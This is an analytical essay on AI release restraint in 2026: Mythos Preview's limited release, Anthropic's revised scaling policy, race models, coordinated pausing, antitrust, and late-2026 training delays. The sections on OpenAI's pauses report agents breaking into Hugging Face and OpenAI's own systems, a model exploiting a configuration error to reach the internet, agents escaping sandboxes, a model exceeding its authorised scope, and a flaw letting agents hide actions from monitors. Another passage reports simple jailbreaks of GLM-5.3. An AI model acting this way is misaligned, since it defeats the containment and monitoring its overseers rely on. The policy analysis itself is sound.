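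Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on a benchmark built from flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a Chinese competitor, but CAISI, the American institute, also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many others to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, but the first one that anybody could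 download appeared less than three months later.

### How much time the withholding bought

If Anthropic had released Mythos in February with weak safeguards, ordinary attackers could have used it about six months before GLM-5.3 gave them similar capabilities. Withholding it could therefore have delayed them by roughly six months at most, or only about two if they could access GPT-5.5 in April and bypass its safeguards. A government able to build or steal its own model may have been delayed less.

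Defenders had less than six months because nobody outside Anthropic could start in February. The first partners had about five months before GLM-5.3 appeared, the organisations that joined in April had at least four, and the 150 that joined in June had two or three. Everyone else depended on these organisations' repairs.

Mythos also had a downloadable equivalent sooner than GPT-2 did, about four months after its announcement rather than six. That is surprising, because two students could afford to copy GPT-2, while only a few companies could attempt to build a model like Mythos. Anthropic also kept its method secret, whereas OpenAI had published one for GPT-2. The most likely explanation is that other developers were already working toward the same capability in 2026 and didn't need Anthropic's method. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 so soon after the Mythos announcement that it can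 hardly have started the model in response.

Restricting a release also works only if unauthorised people can't get access. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, over the internet before publishing the model. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). An unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to TechTrenches, a software developer's blog. Unauthorised access to a hosted model is less serious than a leak of the weights because the company can end it, but even brief access may be enough to find some flaws.

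### What defenders did with it

By 22 May, six weeks after the announcement, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the world's web traffic, found 400 of these and 1,600 less severe bugs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

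Anthropic also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. It published figures for each stage of this work.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, some unchecked at their request | 530 |
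| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14 percent of the serious flaws reported to them. If the other 4,450 findings are confirmed at the same rate as the ones people checked, the scan had found nearly 3,900 real and serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2 percent of them. Some maintainers told Anthropic that they could not keep up and asked it to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and users then had to install the patch.

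These figures come from early in the process. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before making it public, so the deadline for flaws found just before 22 May fell around 20 August, the same month Zhipu released GLM-5.3. Maintainers probably fixed many more flaws over the summer. But judging from the May figures, there seem to have been too few people to check and repair code, so a longer wait would have helped only if those people had kept working through the backlog.

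Companies patched their own software faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale. Some of the repair work therefore didn't depend on early access to Mythos. Anthropic says Project Glasswing prompted many organisations to start checking their code, so the announcement may have helped them more than the model did. The announcement also alarmed governments. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned large banks about the new risks, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*.

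### Whether other developers copied it

OpenAI gave a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, a similarly limited release within about ten days of the Mythos announcement. Zvi, in *AI #164*, calls it less capable than Mythos. The same week, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, only to selected customers. On 30 September, Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, and restricted access to it at first.

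Developers might restrict their models because Anthropic did, or because their models have become dangerous in the same way. If they were responding only to the danger, they would release less capable models more freely. OpenAI didn't do so with GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is some evidence of imitation. But a company would have reason to vet customers for a tool built for security work even if it were weaker than Mythos, and OpenAI could hardly have designed the programme in ten days. A biology model has dangers unrelated to Mythos. Google made its decision after nearly six months of public argument about Mythos, by which time its own model may well have raised similar concerns. OpenAI's reason for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September was that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

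Similar risk probably explains most of this, while Anthropic's example made restriction easier to choose. A company that limits access to its best model usually has to worry that customers will think it is behind schedule or short of computing power, but after April it could say it was doing what Anthropic had done. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2019, when Grover's developers released it in stages and Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. Solaiman and colleagues cite both as signs of a similarly cautious approach, though they don't show that GPT-2 caused either decision.

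Government pressure may also have contributed. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the Mythos disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. A developer that restricts a model to meet officials' expectations is responding to Anthropic only indirectly, but the effect on the public is much the same.

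Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights rather than copy Anthropic's restriction. Users could remove the model's safeguards, and Zhipu cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. This kind of protection ends when one capable developer anywhere declines to restrict its model, no matter how many American companies imitate Anthropic.

### The charge of marketing

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is a good way to advertise its power. Security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He found the low number of patches "fishy" and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. TechTrenches traces the pattern back to GPT-2, when Amodei led the research team at OpenAI, and lists later warnings that came close to a product launch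 or a step towards Anthropic's stock-market listing. The blog admits that it cannot prove anyone timed them deliberately. Anthropic launches products so often that almost any warning would come close to a launch.

Zvi replies that a bluff would have failed quickly. Anthropic had given the model to some of the world's largest technology and security companies, whose engineers would have noticed if it could not find flaws. AISI's tests and Mozilla's 271 repairs also support the claim that the capability was real, and neither organisation had an obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. Schneier's comparison with other models is better supported. By the time he wrote, in June, GPT-5.5 had equalled the first Mythos Preview on AISI's test, although no other model had completed the test when AISI first tested Mythos Preview.

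The 90-day window and the overworked volunteers offer a less suspicious explanation for his complaint about the patches. The complaint is still a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented the project, since finding a flaw protects no one until somebody fixes it. Access was also narrow. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would need tools like these, but by June it had admitted about 200 organisations. Many of the first were companies that already dominate the industry, and they got early access to a product their smaller competitors could not buy.

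Big Technology raised another possibility, that talk of danger was covering for a shortage of computing power. Mythos was larger than Anthropic's earlier models and presumably cost more to run, so the company may have been unable to serve everyone in February. A shortage would matter more to the effect of the refusal than a desire for publicity would, because a company can get good press for a decision that also keeps a dangerous tool from attackers. But if Anthropic lacked the computers for a general release until, say, April, two of the four months would have passed in much the same way without any decision to withhold.

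## A company's promise to pause alone, and why it was withdrawn

Anthropic kept training other models while it held back Mythos. Until February 2026, it had also promised to stop training if its safety measures fell too far behind its models' abilities. It never had to act on that promise, and it withdrew the promise because it had come to believe that a company that stops alone lets less careful companies take the lead.

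### The promise and its exceptions

Anthropic (2023) made the promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the levels that biology laboratories use for handling dangerous germs, and required stronger protection against theft and misuse for more capable models. If its models became too capable for the protections in place, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In a footnote, the company said that a catastrophic risk from its own models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed the same risk. The last version before the company withdrew the promise, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still began with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

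The promise had exceptions, however. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. The promise therefore depended on rivals well before 2026, but many people outside the company thought it was firm. One critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to abandon them.

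Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also credits the old policy with changing how the company worked. Anthropic built software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to build it. He doubts this would have happened without something like the policy. The promise therefore had some effect on safety even though it never stopped a training run.

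### The new wording

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards became industry recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing protections, but according to Williams and Freund, it will add stronger ones only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding safety goals. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

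The company's main reason was that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic (2026) also gave three other reasons. First, its biology tests could no longer show that a model was safe, but they couldn't show that it was dangerous either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, no company could put some of the safeguards in place alone. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against hackers working for the most capable governments, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

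Karnofsky thought meeting the highest levels of the old policy would have required a pause, possibly of several years. That gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached them. Under the new policy, it can report a high risk without having to pause, so it may be more willing to report one.

Critics replied that a company which can rewrite a commitment as soon as it becomes burdensome has not made one. Williams and Freund, who already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, disliked the change at first but came to think it better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured. If they were right, the new policy removed little actual restraint. But it made it easier for other companies to drop their own promises. Zvi asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

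### The argument against pausing alone

In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that is missing. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes this as a candid admission that one company's pause would achieve little. The argument depends on four premises:

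- Rivals are close behind.
- They would not stop.
- They would be less careful.
- A leader has influence that a laggard lacks.

There is good evidence that rivals are close. A model typically leads Epoch AI's index for only about seven weeks, so Anthropic would probably lose its place if it paused for three months. Some people have argued that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind really advance the technology, and that advanced AI would arrive five to ten years later if all three stopped. That estimate looks high now that Zhipu has released a model close to Mythos Preview, although Zhipu could learn from the leaders' work.

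Much less is known about what rivals would do if a leader stopped. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed and no lab paused, so the letter didn't show how companies respond when a competitor has already stopped. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind would treat a lone pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. Their comments imply that they would want a general slowdown, but also suggest that they would not follow a competitor that stopped alone.

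Whether rivals would be less careful depends on which rival takes over. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably lead next, and both adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's. Zhipu, whose users can remove its model's safeguards, would be a much worse substitute, but it would have to overtake several American companies first. Felstead also points out that every lab may believe it is more careful than the others and conclude that it should continue, though they can't all be right. One of Karnofsky's critics observed that a company's carefulness can change. A developer that matches a reckless rival's speed to stay ahead may have to become nearly as reckless.

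This premise matters a great deal because of the others. If rivals would eventually do everything Anthropic declined to do, the refusal could be harmful even if their work were only slightly more dangerous than Anthropic's would have been, unless people used the delay well.

The evidence that being in the lead gives a company influence is mixed. Anthropic's best example is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union now require something similar. But Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, so it did not need the lead to set that example. The limited release of Mythos is better evidence, because governments reacted to a capability that nobody else had. Anthropic also has to use its influence, and Williams and Freund argue that if only regulation can solve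 the problem, the company should be campaigning for it harder than it has.

### The case for a lone pause

Supporters of a lone pause expect rivals to slow down too, because rivals copy the leader. When OpenAI showed with its o1 model in 2024 that training models to reason at length worked well, other developers put huge resources into a method they had only been experimenting with. If a leader stops and keeps its research to itself, its followers have to make the next such discovery themselves. The executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international pause, has given her personal view that a pause by the United States alone would still slow development worldwide, because its competitors would have no American frontier research to imitate.

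Suppose a follower is seven months behind and advances at half its usual speed without a leader to copy. It needs 14 months to reach the point where the leader stopped, so the world gains 14 months rather than seven. Opponents reply that the two countries would then be level, and neither could slow down later without falling behind, even though the systems would be more dangerous by then and a pause more valuable. On this view, a country should keep its lead until it can trade it for an agreement. Supporters answer that the follower might relax once nobody is ahead of it, or might gain a large enough lead to be careful. Opponents consider both less likely than a closer race.

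The copying argument is stronger for distant followers than for close ones such as OpenAI, which evidently didn't need Anthropic's methods to build GPT-5.5.

Supporters of a pause also argue that people believe a costly action more readily than a warning. Anthropic can publish essays about danger while its sales grow, but giving up a training run would cost it money. One proposal is for Anthropic to pause for three months, move all its resources to safety research, let outsiders check that it has stopped, and ask the other labs to join. Supporters point out that after Mythos, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency called for a national AI safety institute. Williams and Freund agree that a pause would have been a credible signal and might have prompted governments to act.

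Karnofsky thinks the signal could backfire. He expects that, in the present political climate, a company that stopped alone would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire. He also argues that the leading company is the most credible one to propose that they all stop, just as an offer of a draw in chess is more credible from the winning player, who gives something up by making it, than from the losing player, who has an obvious reason to want it. A company that has already stopped has less to offer its competitors in return for stopping.

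How others would respond to a pause probably depends as much on the evidence for it as on its cost. A short story published online on 1 April 2026 imagined Anthropic pausing with only a vague statement about inadequate safety techniques, after which investors panicked and five countries quickly called for action. Several readers found the governments' response implausible, recalling that in November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without properly explaining why and had to take him back within days. In a version that one reader thought more realistic, Anthropic first tries to fix the problem, then has the UK's AI Security Institute and other evaluators confirm that it can't. It presents the findings to its rivals and asks Congress to make every company stop. This would take longer, but it would give people who distrust Anthropic a reason to believe it.

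Another argument is that each lab uses the others as its excuse. Anthropic says it can't stop because OpenAI and Google wouldn't, and they can say the same about Anthropic. If one of them stopped, the others would lose only part of this justification. Without Anthropic, for example, OpenAI could still point to Google, xAI and the Chinese developers. The effect would be larger if only two companies were close to the frontier, or if the company that stopped was the one the others feared most.

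### One builder is enough

A technology stays unbuilt only if everyone able to build it refuses. Suppose ten developers decide independently, and each refuses with probability 0.9. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, so there is roughly a two in three chance that somebody builds it. Each developer would have to refuse with probability of about 0.99 for there to be a 90 percent chance that nobody does.

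If one of the ten now promises to refuse for certain, the chance that nobody builds rises only from 35 to 39 percent. If its promise also raises each of the other nine's probability of refusing from 0.9 to 0.95, the chance rises to 63 percent. Most of that increase in this example comes from the promise's effect on the others.

Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research, and the same accident might alarm them all. If all ten always made the same choice, the probability that nobody builds would be 0.9. Evidence that convinces every developer could therefore do far more to prevent building than one developer's firm refusal.

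### What racing does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) is a mathematical model of how competition affects the care that developers take. It makes these assumptions:

1. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters.
2. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
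3. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster for everyone.
5. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s·e* to it. But the reduction also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it *x* if it wins, and with *n* equal teams it wins one race in *n*. The teams have no reason to change their safety when the gain equals the cost:

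*s·e* / *μ* = 1 / *n*, so *s* = *μ* / (*n·e*)

(The maximum is 1.) More rivals and more enmity lower safety. A higher *μ* raises it, because the outcome of a race then depends more on differences in skill and less on cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead of the next team by *Δ*, the runner-up can win only by reducing its safety below *s* − *Δ*. That isn't worth doing if it values the leader's safer win at least as much as its own riskier one, which is the case as long as *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, again up to a maximum of 1, so a larger lead lets it be more careful.

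The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* and *e* are both 1.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

The percentages depend on the chosen values and are not forecasts. If *e* is 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster with five ignorant teams falls from 80 to 60 percent. Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams have information than when they have none, because teams that know they are nearly level take more risks, and close races are more common than large leads. More rivals usually increase the danger too, though this may not hold when there is little enmity and each team knows only its own capability. The best of many teams is likely to be more capable than the best of a few, so it has more room to take precautions.

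Teams in the model can't refuse to race, but removing one gives some idea of what a lone pause might do. If *e* is 1 and three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the leader is ahead by 0.1, so its safety is 0.1. If it drops out, the next team leads by 0.4 and can choose a safety of 0.4. With capabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, the leader's departure reduces safety from 0.4 to 0.05. The effect depends on whether the leader's margin is larger or smaller than its successor's.

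The model leaves out two things central to the dispute over Anthropic. It assumes that all the teams are equally concerned about disaster, so no careless rival can take over. It also leaves out time, so a delay that lets people prepare has no value in it.

### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment would let a developer offer to stop without the risk of stopping alone. In the June essay, Anthropic said its own offer to pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

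Alaga and Schuett had already described such a scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Suppose a new model fails a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and doesn't publish related research. It then notifies other developers, directly or through an auditor, and they do the same. The developer investigates the failure and adds safeguards, and everyone resumes once their models meet agreed safety thresholds.

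The scheme is more limited than a general moratorium because only a dangerous result triggers it. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 percent of 51 experts agreed that labs should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme doesn't define "sufficiently dangerous", or how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it. Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that developers could look at the same ambiguous result and disagree about whether it had triggered the pause.

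Conditional promises can also leave everyone waiting. If each of two companies promises to stop once the other has, both can keep racing without breaking their word. To avoid this, the companies need a common starting date or a rule that the promises take effect once a certain number of companies have signed. One suggestion from the online debate is a private system where chief executives could register that they were worried enough to discuss a pause. It would reveal their names only if at least two had registered, so a worried company would not look weak to a confident one.

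Even a well-designed offer works only if the other companies want a joint pause. Karnofsky doesn't think the current situation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they cooperated. A company that prefers racing even to a pause by everyone would turn the offer down. He sees the commitments about competitors in Anthropic's policy mainly as a statement of intent. Anthropic can't reliably tell what models its rivals are using internally, so a stricter rule might force it into a costly pause that nobody thought useful.

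By July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for the US government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. According to Axios, the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they said competitive pressure prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials. Support for a joint slowdown therefore reached well beyond Anthropic, but the petition did not commit any company to stop. Later that summer OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training without waiting for an agreement.

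Any agreement would need a way for each company to check that the others had stopped. Alaga and Schuett suggest protecting whistleblowers and letting an outside body read documents, interview employees and attend meetings. A pause would be hard to verify from outside a company, because the same computers can serve customers and train models. Inspectors would also learn how advanced each company is. If they shared that with its rivals, they could create the kind of knowledge that is dangerous in the race model. To avoid this, they could report only whether a company had complied.

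### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

American law may forbid the kind of agreement that would work best. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts normally condemn the agreement without considering their reasons. Felstead warns that a court could see a joint pause as such an agreement, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

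The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. If each decides for itself under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement. A formal contract to stop together is the riskiest arrangement. Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which each developer signs its own contract with a shared auditor, whose test results trigger the pause. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit what another could sell. Binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

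Safety might not be an accepted defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out. State attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to.

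The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants it to explain when a safety pause would be lawful. He thinks it would be even better for Congress to require developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities. A company that stops because the law requires it isn't conspiring with its competitors. Such a law would not apply to developers abroad, and Felstead thinks it is unlikely in the near term.

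## The training delays of late 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted part of its model training, though no law required it and the companies had not agreed to stop together. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model first learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks, such as writing a program, and receives higher scores for better results. OpenAI mostly paused RL, while Anthropic's longest delay affects pretraining.

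### OpenAI's pauses

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, without authorisation from anyone at OpenAI. On 20 July the company discovered that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, and it shut down a software service used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then gradually resumed the affected work under stricter security rules.

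On 18 August, OpenAI (2026) announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and was holding back its largest planned RL run. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to gather evidence that the big run would be safe. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted that run on 28 August. It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days later.

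The pause was short, but the new safeguards continue to use computing power. OpenAI now monitors all RL training and testing in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that the monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity itself. With the same computers, it could therefore run about a sixth less of this activity than before. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security.

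The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* reports that OpenAI agents collecting data from US government websites had also gone beyond their tasks shortly before. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company repaired the flaws and resumed RL on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. It now bars internet access during frontier training.

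Outsiders have checked only part of this work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

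On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that had acted outside its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI lost a release planned for October, but it kept what it had learned from the training and could use that in later models. By mid-November it had released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI made all these decisions after finding faults in its own systems. A company whose agents can escape has good reason to fix the problem whatever its competitors do, and the first pauses came before Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. OpenAI's decisions are therefore weak evidence that one developer's restraint spreads to others.

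### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic announced its own first pauses on 31 August, in a post about its alignment and security work. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, RL training in higher-risk simulated environments.

In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. He also wanted industry and democratic governments to manage the pace together, and the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to letting in such evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

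In November, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Anthropic will use the time to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

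*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes several other steps. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better software for detecting misuse, which has delayed some launches. In recent months it moved dozens of technical staff from core capability work to safety and security, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability leads. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making later models more capable.

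Much of the business continued as before. TechTrenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The hold on general release must therefore have begun after 9 November or allowed some new models through. The 14-day wait also exempts research on safety, security and alignment.

The 14-day wait probably slows Anthropic very little. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If the rule had applied to all three, researchers would have spent six weeks of those four months without the newest model. They could still have used the previous one, so they would have lost only the improvement from one model to the next. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90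 days, which would make more difference. If Anthropic trained a new model every five or six weeks, it would often finish one or two more before it could use the first for this research.

### How much six weeks is worth

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. He also wrote that these companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In his first essay he had argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead authoritarian states, or else Chinese projects will pull ahead. By that standard, Anthropic has used a small part of the time available, since six weeks is an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

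The best models have gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index since 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress is 15 × 6/52, or about 1.7 points. Anthropic would lose that much only if all its progress stopped. It can continue RL on its existing models and prepare for the next pretraining run, so the immediate loss is probably smaller. But every model it builds on the delayed one will also arrive later, unless it makes up the time.

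A delay at Anthropic can't set the whole field back by more than Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic would have reached a new capability three weeks before anyone else but arrives six weeks late, the world gets that capability only three weeks later. The field would lose the full six weeks only if Anthropic's lead were at least that long, which is close to the seven weeks that models typically spend at the top of Epoch AI's index.

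### METR's finding on Anthropic's pace

Anthropic's model development was speeding up while Amodei, who runs the company, was asking the industry to slow down. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing employees. On 5 November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

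The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Its best guess was that AI assistance with research accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of this figure. People still ran the research and mostly used the models as assistants.

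The doubling is uncertain for several reasons. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the company's newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

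Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the assessment harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap". Withholding the causes is also a refusal, and it may slow competitors unless they already use similar methods.

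If METR is about right, the acceleration is much larger than the delay. At double the old pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks, or in 92 weeks if it lost six full weeks to the delay. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise to delay pretraining and still improve its models faster in 2027 than it did in 2025.

The finding also bears on Anthropic's safety policy, which includes an early-warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic said in the autumn that it now met the threshold. It responded with a limited delay and new safeguards, and continued training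 other models. Karnofsky had expected the rewritten policy to work roughly this way.

### What rivals released

Google released four Gemini 4 models in about seven weeks. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports that Google unveiled Carbon, the most powerful, in late October and began rolling out Neon, a cheaper and faster model, on 18 November. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* ranks Neon third, with 61 points, on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Webtekno's *Google, Claude Opus 5.5 ve GPT-6.2 Sol’a Rakip Olan Yeni Yapay Zekâ* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol 57 in Google's published comparison.

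These scores show that Google was close enough to Anthropic to benefit from a delay, but they don't prove that it had overtaken Anthropic. The reported comparison has no figure for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released nine days before Neon, and Google wrote that larger, slower models were still ahead. Anthropic also had unreleased models that no public ranking covers. Artificial Analysis called Neon's gain over Carbon small, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*, so Google had probably reached about this level by late October.

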